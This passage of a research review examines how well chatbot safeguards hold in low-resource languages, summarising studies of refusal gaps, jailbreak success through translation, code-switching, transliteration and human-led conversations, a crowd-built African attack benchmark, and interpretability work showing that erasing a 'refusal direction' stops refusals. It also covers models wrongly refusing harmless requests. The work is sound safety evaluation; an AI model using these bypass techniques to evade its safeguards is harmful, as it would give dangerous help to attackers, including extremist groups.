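Human graders judged an average of 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7 percent of the other's. Most other languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of it. An acceptable answer did not have to be a refusal, so these gaps do not measure differences in refusal rates.

Protection against jailbreaking was weakest, especially outside English. In the Japanese team's test, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English. For the other model, the figures were 33 and 23 percent. But these attacks mostly tried to make a model ignore earlier instructions, for instance by getting it to reveal a password, so a large gap is little evidence of whether the model would help someone build a bomb. The testers also put the instructions and the attack into a single message,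 which makes it harder for a model to tell which to obey than in a normal product.

Averages hid differences in both directions. French and English were only about 1 point apart overall, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy requests and 8 to 10 points worse in French on the jailbreaks. Across all languages, English surprisingly scored up to 14 points below the best other language on privacy.

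The judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 percent of Japanese answers, 15 percent of Telugu answers and 8.3 percent of French answers, but on no more than 5 percent of Swahili answers. Its reliability therefore did not follow the amount of data available in a language, which is a reason to check a judge separately in each language, including those with a lot of data.

The exercise Vij and colleagues report is better evidence about how to run a test than about how safe any current chatbot is. They call their results indicative, and the limits they list include the single run, the two models, the uneven translations and the small number of graders. Only one person graded the Farsi answers. Some graders changed their minds when they saw the same answer again, and French and English graders sometimes marked nearly identical answers differently.

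### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, testers send a chatbot 200 harmful requests in English and 200 faithful translations in Hausa, then have people grade every answer.

| Invented results | English | Hausa | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 184 (92%) | 140 (70%) | 22 points |
| Not refused | 16 (8%) | 60 (30%) | 22 points |
| Usable harmful answer | 16 (8%) | 30 (15%) | 7 points |

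The refusal gap is 22 percentage points. If testers treat the two sets as separate samples, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 200 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 200), or about 7 points, so the true gap for requests like these is probably between 15 and 29 points. Testers can also compare the answers pair by pair, because each Hausa request has an English version. This reduces the margin to about 6 points if the chatbot failed in Hausa on every request it failed on in English.

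Half of the 60 Hausa answers are unusable because they are incoherent or wrong, while all 16 English answers are usable. This leaves a gap in usable harmful answers of only 7 points, with a margin of error of about 6, so the testers can only just rule out that there is no difference. A headline about the 22-point gap would be accurate but would overstate how much more help a Hausa speaker could get. If the next version of the chatbot writes better Hausa and refuses no more often, the gap in usable answers could grow towards 22 points.

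Now suppose the company adds Hausa examples to its refusal training, and refusals of harmful Hausa requests rise from 140 to 180. The refusal gap falls from 22 points to 2. The testers also sent 200 harmless Hausa requests before and after the training, and wrongful refusals rose from 10 to 80. Much of the improvement therefore came from refusing more Hausa requests in general, which a test with only harmful requests would not have shown.

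Harmless requests work best in a test when they resemble the harmful ones. Lee and colleagues paired every harmful request with a harmless one that used similar keywords, and found that some models refused the harmless ones up to about twice as often in Korean. Al Sahili and colleagues found that, outside English, one model refused too few harmful requests while another refused too many harmless ones. Harmless requests also show whether a model can use the language. Dahir sent 50 harmless requests in Somali to four models, and three of the models each gave a helpful answer to at most one.

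### A benchmark built by a crowd

The mobile industry body GSMA and the data-science platform Zindi ran a contest to find prompts that made models fail in African languages. It lasted from 20 March to 19 April 2026 and offered $5,000 in prizes. GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* reports that 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attacks, of which the organisers kept 4,216. They published the collection on 29 July, according to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*.

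In *Final Scores Are Live*, Zindi organiser meganomaly (2026) explains how the organisers filtered entries. They removed incomplete entries and near copies. Two model judges then scored each attack on criteria such as whether it was valid and whether the target model had really failed, and a third model settled disagreements. Finally, the attack had to work again under controlled conditions.

Swahili accounts for 33.4 percent of the attacks, Hausa for 21.6, Yoruba for 14.1, Igbo for 9.3, Zulu for 6.4, Afrikaans for 3.7, Amharic for 3.3 and Akan for 3.2. The other ten of the benchmark's 18 African languages, together with the mixed-language prompts, make up about 5 percent, or some 210 attacks. These shares depend partly on who took part and what they chose to submit, so they do not show which languages have the weakest safeguards.

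People who know the region wrote about 900 attacks in Hausa, far more than a small research team could easily produce. But the collection can't show how often models fail, because the organisers kept only attacks that had worked. It also has no matching English versions, so it can't be used to measure the refusal gap between Hausa and English. The organisers kept about one attack in ten, but this is not a success rate because they removed thousands as duplicates.

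The contest targeted models trained or used in Africa, so a different chatbot may do well on the benchmark only because nobody designed the attacks for it. In its account, Zindi doesn't mention checking the judges against native speakers, which matters in languages where model judges may be weak. The final filter also removed attacks that work only some of the time, but an organised user can repeat those until they work. The published material gives no results for any particular model, as tech.africa notes.

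### What most benchmarks leave out

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks, some testing safety and the rest testing general ability in a language. Only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks focused on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 ability benchmarks. Researchers can evidently collect data in these languages but have seldom done so to test safety.

The biggest omission was everyday speech. Of the 27 safety benchmarks, 18 covered only the standard written language, without dialects or messages that mix languages. A test in textbook Hausa would not cover users who switch to English or Arabic for technical terms. Only five benchmarks measured wrongful refusals systematically, and seven did not assess them at all. Only one had been tried in a company's live safety work.

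The review's scores involve a good deal of judgement. One author scored all 37 benchmarks, and the other rescored 12 of them without seeing the first scores. They gave the same score 51 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.43, then settled their disagreements and tightened the definitions. The broad pattern is believable, but small differences in score between benchmarks mean little.

### Dangerous test sets and the missing test

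A plain harmful question gives attackers little they could not have thought of themselves. A working jailbreak is more dangerous, and a usable answer is more dangerous still. Dahir therefore published the requests and overall results but kept the answers private, so anyone who wants to check a particular grade has to rerun the test. The *XGUARD* requests are available only for academic research, a condition that depends largely on users' honesty.

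Publishing the African benchmark requires more care than publishing a list of questions because its attacks reliably worked on at least one model. Publishers can warn the affected developers first and give them time to fix the weaknesses. Publication also makes a test less useful, since companies may train on the questions and raise their scores without making the model safer in general. Testers can keep some of the requests private and let trusted outsiders run them, though the public then has to rely on those outsiders.

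No public test appears to combine a detailed set of terrorist use cases with low-resource languages. The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark's pilot was in English, and *XGUARD* has no low-resource-language test. Lee and colleagues included 370 tasks on political violence and terrorism, but they tested Korean, which is a well-resourced language. The African benchmark comes closest. GSMA lists extremism among the harms the benchmark covers, but not among the eight most common categories, the smallest of which makes up 6.1 percent of attacks. If extremism is its own category, it has at most about 257 attacks, of which perhaps 55 would be in Hausa.

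Digital Public Square and its partner are preparing a test of conversations about radicalisation, in which experts will check the grades that AI models assign, but their description of the test does not mention low-resource languages. A Hausa test of attack planning would also need graders who can read Hausa and judge whether the advice would work. Few people can do both, so a Hausa speaker might have to translate the answers for a weapons specialist. The translations would have to be kept secure, because someone could use them to plan an attack.

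## How much protection is lost outside English

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages and got past GPT-4's safeguards in 79 percent of cases. In high-resource languages the rate stayed below 15 percent, according to Lemofouet and colleagues. The same year, Deng and colleagues found that chatbots were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Researchers still cite both figures, but the models tested are no longer available. Studies from 2025 and 2026 report results ranging from almost no gap to an almost complete loss of refusals, and the choice of model explains much of the difference.

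### Plain requests

In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) sent the same 200 harmful requests to six models in ten languages, including English, Spanish, Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. The requests covered crime, hacking, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. The researchers then used GPT-4o to classify the answers as safe or unsafe.

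Without a jailbreak, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 4 percent of requests in English and 3 to 8 percent in the other nine languages. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were 6 percent in English and 1.5 to 6 percent in the other languages. A rate of 5 percent from 200 requests has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

The four open-weight models lost far more protection. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, gave unsafe answers to 6 percent of requests in English, 45 percent in Swahili and 54 percent in Bengali. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B still gave unsafe answers to 49.5 percent of requests in Telugu, so size alone did not solve the problem. A low rate of unsafe answers in English did not guarantee a low rate in other languages either. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B had the lowest English rate of all six models, at 2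 percent, but its rate in Swahili was 39.5 percent.

*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) also suggests that translation alone has mostly stopped working against commercial chatbots. Marx and Dunaiski tested seven commercial models from 2024 and early 2025 in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. With single translated requests, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10 percent of the time (17.4 percent in Zulu and 13 percent in Swahili). Deng and colleagues had recorded a rate of 83.5 percent for GPT-3.5 in Swahili on the same collection of requests.

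Marx and Dunaiski kept only the 47 requests whose translations scored best, so DeepSeek's 17.4 percent is about eight answers. A statistical test showed no clear effect of language on whether an answer was harmful. But English had the lowest rate of harmful answers for every model, and a test on so small a sample could easily miss a gap of several percentage points.

### Refusals in Somali

Somali has 15 to 20 million native speakers and is the main language of Somalia, where al-Shabaab is fighting. Dahir tested four open-weight models in Somali, all small enough to run on an ordinary Apple computer. He used plain requests, with no jailbreaks or follow-up questions.

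Llama 3.1 8B refused all 100 requests in English but only 7 in Somali, a refusal gap of 93 percentage points. The gap was 78 points for Cohere's Aya 23, 71 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 40 for Google's Gemma 2. The gap was wide in every category of harm, including weapons of mass destruction, although each category had only 10 to 20 requests.

Refusals were about 70 points lower in Somali than in English, but harmful compliance was only about 2 points higher. The four models together complied with 21 of 400 harmful requests in English and 30 of 400 in Somali. Most of the responses that replaced refusals were off-topic or garbled.

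Dahir reviewed the 30 Somali answers that had counted as compliance and found only nine coherent passages in Somali, all from Gemma. Some of the others mixed Somali with computer code, which might still help someone writing malware. Dahir did not score how dangerous the answers were.

In Somali, Aya refused 5 of the 100 harmful requests (5%) and 17 of the 50 harmless ones (34%). Somali is not among the 23 languages Cohere lists for this model, but anyone can download the model and use it in Somali.

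Some of the gap may come from the test conditions. Dahir gave every model a standing instruction in English to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", which may have had more effect on the English answers. Three of the four models also ran in compressed form, which may have damaged their Somali more than their English. Neither is likely to account for a gap of 93 points.

### How scoring changes the result

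*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) covers 18 languages, more than the other studies, and groups them into four tiers by how much training text is available. English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French are in the top tier, and Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese are in the bottom tier. The researchers machine-translated 385 harmful requests and tested them on three small open-weight models.

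Translated requests succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B about 8 percent of the time in the top tier and over 70 percent in the lower two. The rate reached 97 percent in Zulu and 100 percent in Yoruba. Bottom-tier requests succeeded less often against the other two models, averaging about 55 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B and 35 percent for Aya Expanse, a later model in Cohere's Aya series.

Ifebi and colleagues report a sharp drop in refusals between the second tier of languages (Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese) and the third (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili). They paired each language with four attack types, giving 16 combinations per tier. Llama mostly refused in 12 of the second-tier combinations (75 percent) and 5 of the third-tier ones (31 percent). With only four languages in each tier, choosing a few different ones could have moved the boundary between the tiers or made it less clear.

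Translated requests in Swahili succeeded 96 percent of the time on Qwen and 95 percent on Aya, more often than in several languages with less training text. The amount of training text is a rough guide to how well safeguards work in a language, so testers have to check each language separately.

These success rates are high partly because of how Ifebi and colleagues scored the answers. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave a coherent answer that was not a refusal. They judged coherence by an answer's language, characters and length, so a fluent paragraph on the wrong subject could count as a success. In Dahir's test, 93 of Llama's Somali answers were not refusals, but only 12 of those complied with the request.

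Two of the studies tested Qwen 2.5 7B in Swahili with requests from the same collection. Ifebi and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 96 percent. Atil and colleagues got 36 percent in a second run with 520 requests, but they counted only answers that their judge called unsafe and left out invalid ones. The translations may have differed too, but most of the 60-point difference probably comes from the scoring.

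The studies also judged answers differently. Atil and colleagues had their judge read each answer in its original language, because it made more mistakes with translations in early trials. Ifebi and colleagues translated the answers into English before scoring them with a safety filter, because the filter is less reliable in other languages. Both choices are defensible, but a bad translation can obscure a politely worded refusal.

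### Jailbreaks in other languages

A model's safeguards can work equally well across languages on plain requests but differ widely once someone uses a jailbreak. Atil and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers to 6 percent of plain requests in both English and Swahili. They then repeated the requests with an adversarial-prompt jailbreak that other researchers had published. The rate fell to 0 percent in English, where the model usually detected the jailbreak, and rose to 47.5 percent in Swahili, 45 percent in Chinese and 44 percent in Turkish.

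The larger run gave almost the same result, with 0.2 percent in English and 51 percent in Swahili. Atil and colleagues had not yet found a native speaker to check the judge's work in Swahili, so that figure is less certain than those for Chinese and Turkish. The same jailbreak worked on GPT-4o 15 percent of the time in English and 82 percent in Bengali.

A company that tested only plain requests could truthfully report equal protection in English and Swahili, even if a trained user was much more likely to get past the safeguards in Swahili than in English.

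Atil and colleagues conclude instead that jailbreaks reverse the usual pattern and make high-resource languages more vulnerable. This is true of the smaller open-weight models. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the adversarial-prompt jailbreak worked 99 percent of the time in English and 58 percent in Telugu. On GPT-4o, however, its success rate averaged 21 percent in the four high-resource languages and 53 percent in the three low-resource ones, and on Llama 3.1 70B the averages were 43 and 85 percent. The reversal also depends on the type of attack. With the other attack they tried, a logic jailbreak, GPT-4o failed at similar rates in most languages.

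*Minionese* adds two attack types that resemble everyday writing: code-switching (mixing languages) and transliteration (writing a language in another script). Code-switching with Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní succeeded 42 to 85 percent of the time on two of the models, by the study's generous standard for success. Transliteration worked very well in some languages and almost never in others. Mixing languages is normal in much of Africa, as Lemofouet and colleagues point out, so a user there might weaken a model's safeguards without intending to.

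### When human testers take over

Marx and Dunaiski also tested whole conversations, which are closer to how an organised user works. They took 55 conversations in which people had got harmful answers from a chatbot in English, machine-translated the users' messages, and sent them one at a time to each of the seven models. The conversations produced harmful answers 72.7 percent of the time in English, 69.4 percent in Afrikaans, 62.3 percent in Swahili, 49.1 percent in Zulu and 45.7 percent in Xhosa.

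English therefore looks like the least protected of the five languages, but the comparison is biased toward that result because the collection contains only conversations that had already worked in English. A collection of conversations that had worked in Zulu might have produced a different ranking.

Marx and Dunaiski next gave the opening messages to native speakers, who corrected the language and continued the conversation for up to ten messages. The average success rate across the five languages rose from 59.8 to 75.8 percent. It was 89.4 percent in Afrikaans, 88.1 percent in English, and about 58 to 63 percent in the other three.

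Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality decides whether such attacks work in low-resource languages. Human testers raised the success rate by 12.3 points in Xhosa and 12.7 in Zulu, but this is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems, because they also raised it by 15.3 points in English, where nothing needed translating. A person who reads each answer and adapts the next message does better than a fixed script in any language, and that alone could account for the gains in Xhosa and Zulu.

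The two averages are also not directly comparable. The scripted figure covers all seven models, while the human testers used only three. They did not test Claude 3.5 Haiku, which resisted best, or two of the models that failed most often. A simple average of the five languages is 72.1 percent, so the human average seems to give more weight to languages with more conversations. The testers judged for themselves whether they had succeeded, and Swahili had only one tester.

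In Zulu, one tester succeeded in 29 percent of conversations and another in 79 percent, a larger gap than between any two languages' averages. Each tester held few conversations, so some of the gap is luck, but skill seems to have mattered at least as much as language. A group that trains a few people and sends them everyone's questions, as Boko Haram's AI units reportedly did, would be using its most skilled people.

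| Study | Models | Requests | Counted as failure | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atil and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 200 plain | Unsafe answer | 4–6% | 1.5–8% |
| Atil and colleagues | Four open-weight | 200 plain | Unsafe answer | 2–13.5% | 3.5–54% |
| Atil and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 200 with adversarial-prompt jailbreak | Unsafe answer | 0–15% | 5–82% |
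| Dahir | Four small open-weight | 100 plain | No clear refusal | 0–17% | 40–95% (Somali) |
| Dahir | Same four | Same 100 | Compliance | 0–17% | 4–12% (Somali) |
| Ifebi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 385 plain | Coherent answer, no refusal | About 8% (whole top tier) | Over 70% (lower two tiers) |
| Marx and Dunaiski | Seven commercial | 47 plain | Harmful answer | Under 10% | Up to 17.4% |
| Marx and Dunaiski | Seven commercial | 55 scripted conversations | Harmful answer | 72.7% | 45.7–69.4% |
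| Marx and Dunaiski | Three commercial | Conversations led by people | Harmful answer | 88.1% | 58.0–89.4% |

Ranges run from the lowest to the highest result for a single model or language, except in the last two rows, which give averages across models.

### Poor language skills as accidental protection

Bad translation seems to protect models to some extent, although the results from human testers do not prove it. In the scripted conversations, success rates closely tracked translation quality, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92. Xhosa and Zulu had the worst translations and also drew more irrelevant and nonsensical answers. With only four translated languages, other explanations are possible. For example, Afrikaans had the best translations, but models may also handle it better because it is closely related to Dutch. The Korean tests by Lee and colleagues also suggest that bad translation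 offers some protection, since jailbreaks that testers had refined in English became much less effective when translated.

An attack in a low-resource language can fail in two ways. A poor translation may cause the model to misinterpret the request, or the model may interpret it correctly but be unable to write a usable answer. Neither failure is a safeguard, and both become less likely as translation software and models improve. Someone writing in their native language does not face the first problem, because they don't need to translate the request.

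In Dahir's Somali data, Llama gave 19 answers clear enough to classify, of which 12 complied and 7 refused. As a rough estimate, if a later version wrote clear Somali every time and kept the same proportions, it would comply with about 63 of 100 harmful requests instead of 12. The same calculation for Gemma gives about 14 instead of 10, because Gemma already refused most of the requests it answered clearly.

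This risk may not materialise, since a model that learns a language better may also get better at recognising harmful requests in it. Gemma had the best Somali of the four models and refused far more often than the others, but it also produced all nine coherent harmful passages. Better Somali seems to have led to both more refusals and more usable harmful text. Which of them grows faster will probably depend on how much refusal training carries over to the language.

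On plain requests, the safeguards of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 held up about as well in Swahili and Bengali as in English, which is encouraging. Both models handle these two languages much better than a small open-weight model does. The outlook is worse for long conversations. In Marx and Dunaiski's study, attacks succeeded about as often in Afrikaans, the low-resource language with the best translations, as in English, where the rate was close to 90 percent. If Zulu and Xhosa follow the same pattern, protection in those languages will fall to the English level, closing the gap.

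### What the newest system cards report

All the commercial models in these studies are old by the standards of late 2026, so the companies' own tests are the main evidence about current models. For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic published only one combined rate for seven languages, including Arabic, English and French.

That combined rate still limits how bad the result in any one language could be. With the instructions that Anthropic adds on its website, Fable 5.1 failed on 0.47 percent of harmful requests. If the seven languages had equal shares of the requests and every failure was in the same language, that language's failure rate would be about 3.3 percent, so the website version must have done well on plain requests in all seven. Without those instructions, the model failed on 5.33 percent, and the same calculation allows a failure rate of up to 37 percent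 in one language. Developers who build their own products on the model start without the instructions.

The true differences are probably much smaller than that ceiling. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes "minimal differences" across the same seven languages. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November.

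Anthropic also ran longer conversations in which a simulated user gradually steered the model towards harm. Without the website's instructions, the new model did worse than its predecessor on violent extremism. It was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic names languages only for its single-request tests, so readers cannot tell whether it ran these conversations in any language other than English. Given the Sonnet 4 results in Swahili, outsiders most need to see tests of conversations and jailbreaks in other languages.

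OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including requests for help with planning violent attacks, but this comparison does not measure differences between languages. In a training data summary published for the EU, OpenAI describes "strong English coverage" and substantial amounts of text in the EU's official languages and others from around the world. Training on text in a language does not guarantee that a model will refuse harmful requests in that language.

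### Languages of the conflict zones

Anthropic's seven languages cover English in Nigeria, French in Mali and the Central African Republic, and Arabic in Yemen, but not Somali, Swahili, Hausa or Kanuri. The independent studies cover Somali and Swahili but not Hausa or Kanuri, so they don't measure the refusal gap in the two languages a fighter in Borno State is most likely to speak at home.

Arabic may be the more relevant language for Boko Haram, since Juelich's impression was that members mostly used English and Arabic with chatbots. Atil and colleagues found little difference between the two. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 5.5 percent of plain requests in Arabic and 4 percent in English, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 2 percent in Arabic and 6 percent in English. The widest gap for either model came with the adversarial-prompt jailbreak in the larger run, where Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers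 to 16 percent of requests in Arabic and almost none in English.

GPT-4o was one of the chatbots available during the period the former fighters described. Against the logic jailbreak, it failed on 65 percent of requests in Arabic and 61 percent in English. A user trained in that technique would have gained almost nothing by switching from English to Arabic.

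## Why models refuse less in low-resource languages

A model that refuses a request in English but answers it in Amharic may have failed to detect that the Amharic request is harmful, perhaps because it was trained on too little Amharic text. Or it may have detected the harm but not refused, because its training taught it to refuse mainly in English. A tester cannot tell which happened from the answer alone, but the remedies differ. A model that fails to detect harm in Amharic needs training on a lot more Amharic text. If it does detect the harm, its developer may only need to adjust its threshold for refusing.

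Researchers have tried to distinguish between the two explanations by examining the internal states of open-weight models. In this work, a model "recognises" harmful requests if its internal state for them differs consistently from its state for harmless ones.

### Measuring harm inside a model

A language model processes a request in a series of layers, 28 to 42 in the models most of these studies use. After each layer, its internal state is a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers usually read the list at the end of the request, because the answer depends on what the model has computed by then.

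Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, turned these lists into a measuring tool. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the internal states for each group. The harmful average minus the harmless average gives a direction, like an arrow that points from a typical harmless request towards a typical harmful one. A request's score is its projection on that direction, meaning how far along the arrow it lies:

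v = (harmful average − harmless average) / length of that difference

s(x) = h(x) · v

Here h(x) is the internal state for request x, and dividing by the length makes the arrow v one unit long. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. Harmful requests should get higher scores than harmless ones.

A score like this could correlate with refusals without influencing them, so Arditi and colleagues also changed the models' internal states directly. In 13 open-weight chat models, erasing the direction stopped most refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Researchers therefore call this direction the "refusal direction."

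### An invented example

Suppose a model refuses any request that scores 5 or more. All the scores below are invented.

| | Harmful request | Harmless request | What the model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8 | 2 | The harmful request |
| Other language | 4 | 1 | Nothing |
| Other language, 1.5 added | 5.5 | 2.5 | The harmful request |
| Other language, 4.5 added | 8.5 | 5.5 | Both requests |

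In the other language, the harmful request still scores well above the harmless one, so the scores can still be used to tell them apart. But both scores fall below 5, the threshold for refusal, so the model refuses neither request. Adding 1.5 to every score makes the model refuse only the harmful request. Adding 4.5 makes it refuse both.

If both requests had scored 2 in the other language, adding the same amount to each score would not have helped, because they would still be equal. In that case, the model would have failed to recognise the harm.

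### Models that detect harm but do not refuse

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (June 2026) argue in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that real models behave much like the one in the example. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each. They sorted the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Ten were high-resource, seven were mid-resource, and six were low-resource: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

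The models refused an average of 87.9 percent of harmful requests in the high-resource languages, 78.9 percent in the middle group and 43.9 percent in the low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues then computed a single direction from all ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the other languages. Removing this direction cut refusals in the high-resource languages to almost zero in Qwen and below 15 percent in Gemma and Llama, so it does affect whether the models refuse.

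AUC measures how well the scores separate the two kinds of request. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above 0.5. In several cases the AUC was high although the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful requests.

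AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be a perfect 1 in both languages of the invented example. It doesn't reflect how high the scores are, and harmful requests scored lower in the low-resource languages. When Aziz and colleagues added the direction to the internal states, refusals in these languages recovered, but they had to add more of it than in high-resource languages.

Adding the direction to every request could make the model refuse harmless ones too. Aziz and colleagues therefore built a small classifier that uses the model's internal state to label each request harmful or harmless. Their method adds the direction when the label is harmful and removes it otherwise. They trained the classifier on high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, and left the model unchanged.

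| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, low-resource | Low-resource, with classifier | Harmless refused, low-resource, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% | 62.7% | 13.5% and 20.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% | 90.8% | 10.1% and 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% | 48.0% | 5.9% and 6.5% |

In Gemma, just 64 examples raised refusals in low-resource languages almost to the high-resource level. A model that could not detect harm in those languages at all could not have improved this much from so few examples.

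The examples in the target language mattered most for Llama. With a classifier trained only on high-resource languages, Llama refused 24.3 percent of harmful low-resource requests, fewer than with no classifier. The cut-off that suited French and German was evidently wrong for Amharic and Khmer, so the classifier probably labelled many harmful requests harmless and removed the direction from them.

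### Failures that remain after the repair

Even with the classifier, the models failed to refuse many harmful requests, for reasons that varied by model. In Gemma, the classifier had labelled 93.7 percent of these requests harmless. In Qwen, it had correctly labelled 67.8 percent of them harmful, but the model still did not refuse after the direction was added. Llama's failures were split about evenly between these two causes.

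Qwen in Amharic is the extreme case. The classifier labelled 83.6 percent of the harmful requests as harmful, yet for more than half of all harmful requests, Qwen still did not refuse even though the label was correct and the direction was added. This fits the view that the model detects harm without acting on it, but it also shows that something after the score must be failing, in addition to the score being low.

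Qwen may refuse less in Amharic because it cannot write a clear refusal in the language. The judge that graded the answers counted garbled or irrelevant text as a non-refusal, and Dahir found that most non-refusals in Somali were useless. Aziz and colleagues did not grade how harmful the answers were, so some of Qwen's non-refusals may have been gibberish.

A refusal does not always show that the model recognized a request as harmful. Without the classifier, Qwen refused 43.5 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba and 39.8 percent of harmless ones, so it hardly distinguished between them.

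### Evidence that recognition is weaker too

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, attribute more of the problem to models failing to recognize harmful requests. In the 14 languages they studied, refusal directions point roughly the same way. Removing the English direction made models comply in the other languages too, and removing directions derived from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) also supports a shared mechanism. It identifies neurons, the small computing units inside a model, that contribute to refusals in both English and other languages.

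But Wang and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless requests formed less distinct groups outside English. They measured this with a silhouette score, which is higher when each group is compact and far from the other. Llama's score was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese. Harmful requests that the model answered lay between the two groups.

The silhouette score predicts refusals poorly, though. Llama's score was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), but it complied with 82.9 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5 percent in German. Wang and colleagues explain that the Yoruba requests formed compact groups that were still poorly separated.

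Much of the disagreement with Aziz and colleagues comes from the choice of measure. In the invented example, the distance between the harmful and harmless scores falls from 6 in English to 3 in the other language, but their order stays the same. A measure of distance would show weaker separation, while AUC, which depends only on order, would not change. Both descriptions are correct. Harmful requests whose scores had fallen towards those of the harmless ones would also lie between the two groups, where Wang and colleagues found them.

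The results for Yoruba and Zulu are harder to reconcile. In *Minionese*, Ifebi and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each language on the model's internal states. The classifiers easily identified harmful requests in languages with a moderate amount of text, even where the model often failed to refuse them. But in Yoruba and Zulu, their accuracy fell close to chance in the later layers. Aziz and colleagues could identify harmful requests in Yoruba well from internal states, even though two of their three models were also used in *Minionese*.

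The choice of test requests may explain part of this. Aziz and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both took their harmful requests from collections of attacks and their harmless ones from a general set of everyday instructions. The two sets also differ in subject, so a model could separate them by detecting words about weapons or hacking. Ifebi and colleagues made a harder and better test by replacing only the harmful phrases in each harmful request to produce a harmless one with the same structure and length.

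The studies also used different layers. Aziz and colleagues measured near the middle of each model, where harm could be detectable even if it fades in later layers. Testing their direction on the *Minionese* pairs would show how much each difference matters. Until someone does that, "action failure" is a well-supported explanation for languages such as Swahili in these models, but a less certain one for Yoruba.

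Aziz and colleagues also tested requests in five Indonesian varieties, including some about locally sensitive topics such as regional separatism. Their classifier missed about 3 percent of these local requests, but even after it had flagged them, Qwen still failed to refuse 39 percent and Llama 50 percent. The harmless requests in this test were again everyday instructions, so the low miss rate doesn't show that the classifier could tell a separatist's plan from a student's question about separatism. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) argues that the shared refusal direction fails for culturally localised harm in four African languages.

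### Transliteration and mixed languages

Most of these studies translate whole requests. Ifebi and colleagues concluded that safeguards fail for different reasons when users transliterate or code-switch.

They found that when a request was translated into a language such as Hindi or Turkish, the model usually registered the harm, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. In the lowest-resource languages, the harm signal often broke down. They attribute failures on transliterated text, such as Korean or Arabic written in Latin letters, to an earlier step, where the model may lose the meaning before it can register any harm. They say code-switching disrupts how the model identifies a request's language, which would explain why it gets past refusals in high- and low-resource languages alike.

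The explanation for translated requests has the most support, because the main measurements of models' internal states cover those requests. For code-switching, Ifebi and colleagues rely more on the pattern of successful attacks, which could have other explanations. The distinction still matters to developers, because lowering the refusal threshold for Korean may do nothing for Korean written in Latin letters if the harm signal is already gone.

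Ifebi and colleagues also compared the directions that separate harmful from harmless requests in each language. The angle between the English direction and those of other high-resource languages was about 40 to 65 degrees, while for the lowest-resource languages it was 85 to 90 degrees. A signal along another language's direction counts towards the English score in proportion to the cosine of the angle, so half of it counts at 60 degrees and only about 9 percent at 85 degrees.

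These angles seem to contradict the finding by Wang and colleagues that refusal directions are roughly parallel. However, Wang and colleagues found the directions by subtracting averages, while Ifebi and colleagues used the weights of trained classifiers. Such weights can be noisy when there are only a few hundred examples and each internal state contains thousands of numbers, and noise alone would push the angles towards 90 degrees. The ranking of the languages is therefore more informative than the exact angles.

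### Differences between models

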